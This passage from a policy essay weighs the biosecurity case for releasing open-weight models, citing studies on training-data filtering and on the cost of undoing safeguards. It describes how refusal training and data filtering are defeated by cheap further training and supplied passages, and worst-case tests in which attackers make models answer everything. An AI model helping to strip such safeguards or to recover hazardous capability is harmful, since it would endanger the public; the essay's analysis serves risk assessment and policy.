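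The third disagreement matters most for the burden of proof. Reviewers wanted to know how much an open model would help someone whom a closed model had refused. OpenAI replied that this comparison would reveal little, because closed models seldom refuse the harmless questions in most of its tests. That is probably true, but it also means that these tests cannot measure how much an attacker gains from being able to make an open model answer everything, which is one of its main attractions.

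### Leaving the dangerous material out

A developer can make an inability argument more durable by keeping dangerous material out of the training data, so that an attacker has to teach the model that material. Training a model to refuse leaves its knowledge largely intact, and researchers have repeatedly recovered such knowledge with a little further training.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training language models from scratch with and without certain biology texts. Their strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of documents. The filtered models did badly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons, and the team found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The models also resisted further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

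These were small models, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the tests were mostly multiple choice. The protection also failed when the user supplied a passage containing the missing information, because the filtered models could use it to answer. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if someone can find the passage with a search tool, the model probably adds little. This is a good reply when the person only needs to look up a fact, but weaker when a novice has found the right paper and cannot understand it. Another safeguard made the models worse at using such passages, but none of the defences held when the testers combined further training with supplied text.

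The computing needed to undo the filter would cost less than $100, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). Getting the right text may be a bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that the harmless documents and questions they used had cost over $200,000 to prepare, and that real weapons material would require rarer expertise. But once one person succeeds, anyone can copy the retrained model.

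Partial filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI removed hazardous biology from gpt-oss's training data and cut several broader biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way, and found no substantial difference in biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that companies which mentioned filtering did not specify precisely what they had removed or how they had checked that it worked. A regulator would need both pieces of information to judge an inability argument.

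### Models that design biology

Biological design models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Scientists use them to predict the effects of mutations and to propose new molecules. Most are open-weight, and many come from universities and nonprofit institutes that have little money for safety testing.

Evo 2, one of the best known of these models, was trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA, according to *Probing 3D Chromatin Structure Awareness in Evo2 DNA Language Model* (2026). Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, animals and plants. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) used Evo 2 for its experiments partly because this exclusion was deliberate. Maiwald and colleagues summarise other work in which researchers trained Evo 2 on the missing genomes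 and improved some of its dual-use abilities. Those researchers could not tell how much the exclusion had achieved, because there was no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with.

Maiwald and colleagues made that comparison with protein models of up to 3 billion parameters, training matching versions with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the larger models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but barely affected their predictions for other proteins. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral mutations (95% interval 13 to 60%), compared with 99% as much on other mutations. One family of viruses accounted for most of the effect, and some others showed almost none.

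However, further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model. Most of the missing data are also public, unlike the expertise needed to build a weapon. Undoing the filter cost more in larger models, so the cost might become a real obstacle for much larger ones.

An academic group would find it hard to prove that such a model is safe. Training the 3-billion-parameter model from scratch would cost roughly $19,000 at the same computing prices, while the eight-week laboratory trial with novices cost about 100 times as much. The group also would not know what score to aim for, since no benchmark yet links these models' test results to biological risk.

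Putting part of the burden on whoever holds the most dangerous data may be more practical. The filtered models learned little about one virus family from data on others, so restricting data on a few families could limit what new models learn. This would work best for unpublished data. DNA screening would remain a later barrier to anyone trying to make what a model had designed.

### Four months behind

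As of mid-2026, few developers of open-weight models had run worst-case tests like OpenAI's. So there is little public evidence of how capable in biology an attacker could make the leading models, and outsiders have to guess from more general measures.

Epoch AI, which tracks AI capabilities, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general index since January. It had earlier put the lag at three months, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap has widened slightly since October 2025. The lag in cyber capabilities was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which ranks Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model in that field.

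*How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, says standard tests are incomplete because they leave out the software that developers train their models to use. None of these figures is specific to biology.

Even a lag of eight months would be short. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out dangerous capabilities in Claude Opus 4. If open-weight models were eight months behind in biology too, one with similar abilities would have been available by about January 2026, and anyone could have removed its safeguards. Safeguards on closed models would then mostly give people time to prepare other defences.

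### When a similar model is already public

OpenAI also defended the release of gpt-oss by arguing that it would add little to what people could already download. The retrained model scored highest on some biology tests, but at least one other open-weight model came close on most of them. OpenAI had not retrained those rivals, so the comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. Wallace and colleagues concluded that it might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

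The timing of the tests affected this conclusion. At first, OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that retrained gpt-oss was generally better. Two stronger models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during the review. When OpenAI added them to the comparison, most of gpt-oss's advantage disappeared, although gpt-oss itself was no more or less dangerous than before.

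This marginal-risk defence is reasonable for a single release, as it is for calculators, but every release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose a rule allows any model that is no more than 10% better at dangerous biology than the best one already public. After eight releases, the best public model could be more than twice as good, even though every developer obeyed the rule. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn about this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

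A fixed baseline, like Anthropic's, avoids this problem. However, once one public model has exceeded the limit, blocking an equivalent model would do little good. The burden of proof therefore matters most for the first open-weight model to exceed the limit, because its developer cannot point to an equivalent. Later developers could point to that model, but they should have to show that theirs is no more useful to an attacker in practice. Two models with the same test scores may still differ in how often they make things up, how easy they are to retrain and what kind of computer they need.

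### A burden for some developers or for all

If only American companies had to prove that their open-weight models were safe, many users would switch to foreign models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, which all come from Chinese companies. Attackers could switch as easily as hospitals, much as some OxyContin users moved to heroin, so American developers might lose customers without the risk falling much. A government can impose duties on foreign companies that offer models in its country, as the EU does, but it would struggle to stop people from downloading copies hosted abroad.

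If every country required near-certain proof, the most capable open-weight models would probably disappear, because no developer can test everything that future attackers might do with the weights. Losing these models would harm both users and researchers. A clinic can run an open-weight model cheaply without sending patients' records to an AI company, and OpenAI thinks such models may be especially valuable in global health. Outside researchers can also study open-weight models in ways they cannot study closed ones. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models for this purpose.

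A limit on uplift would be less drastic. OpenAI's tests show that a large company can at least produce relevant evidence before an open release, though a small developer could not easily spend millions of dollars attacking its own model. Regulators could reasonably demand a wider safety margin for open models than for closed ones, because an open release cannot be undone. A developer can wait for better evidence and publish later, but the delay reduces the risk only if nobody else publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.
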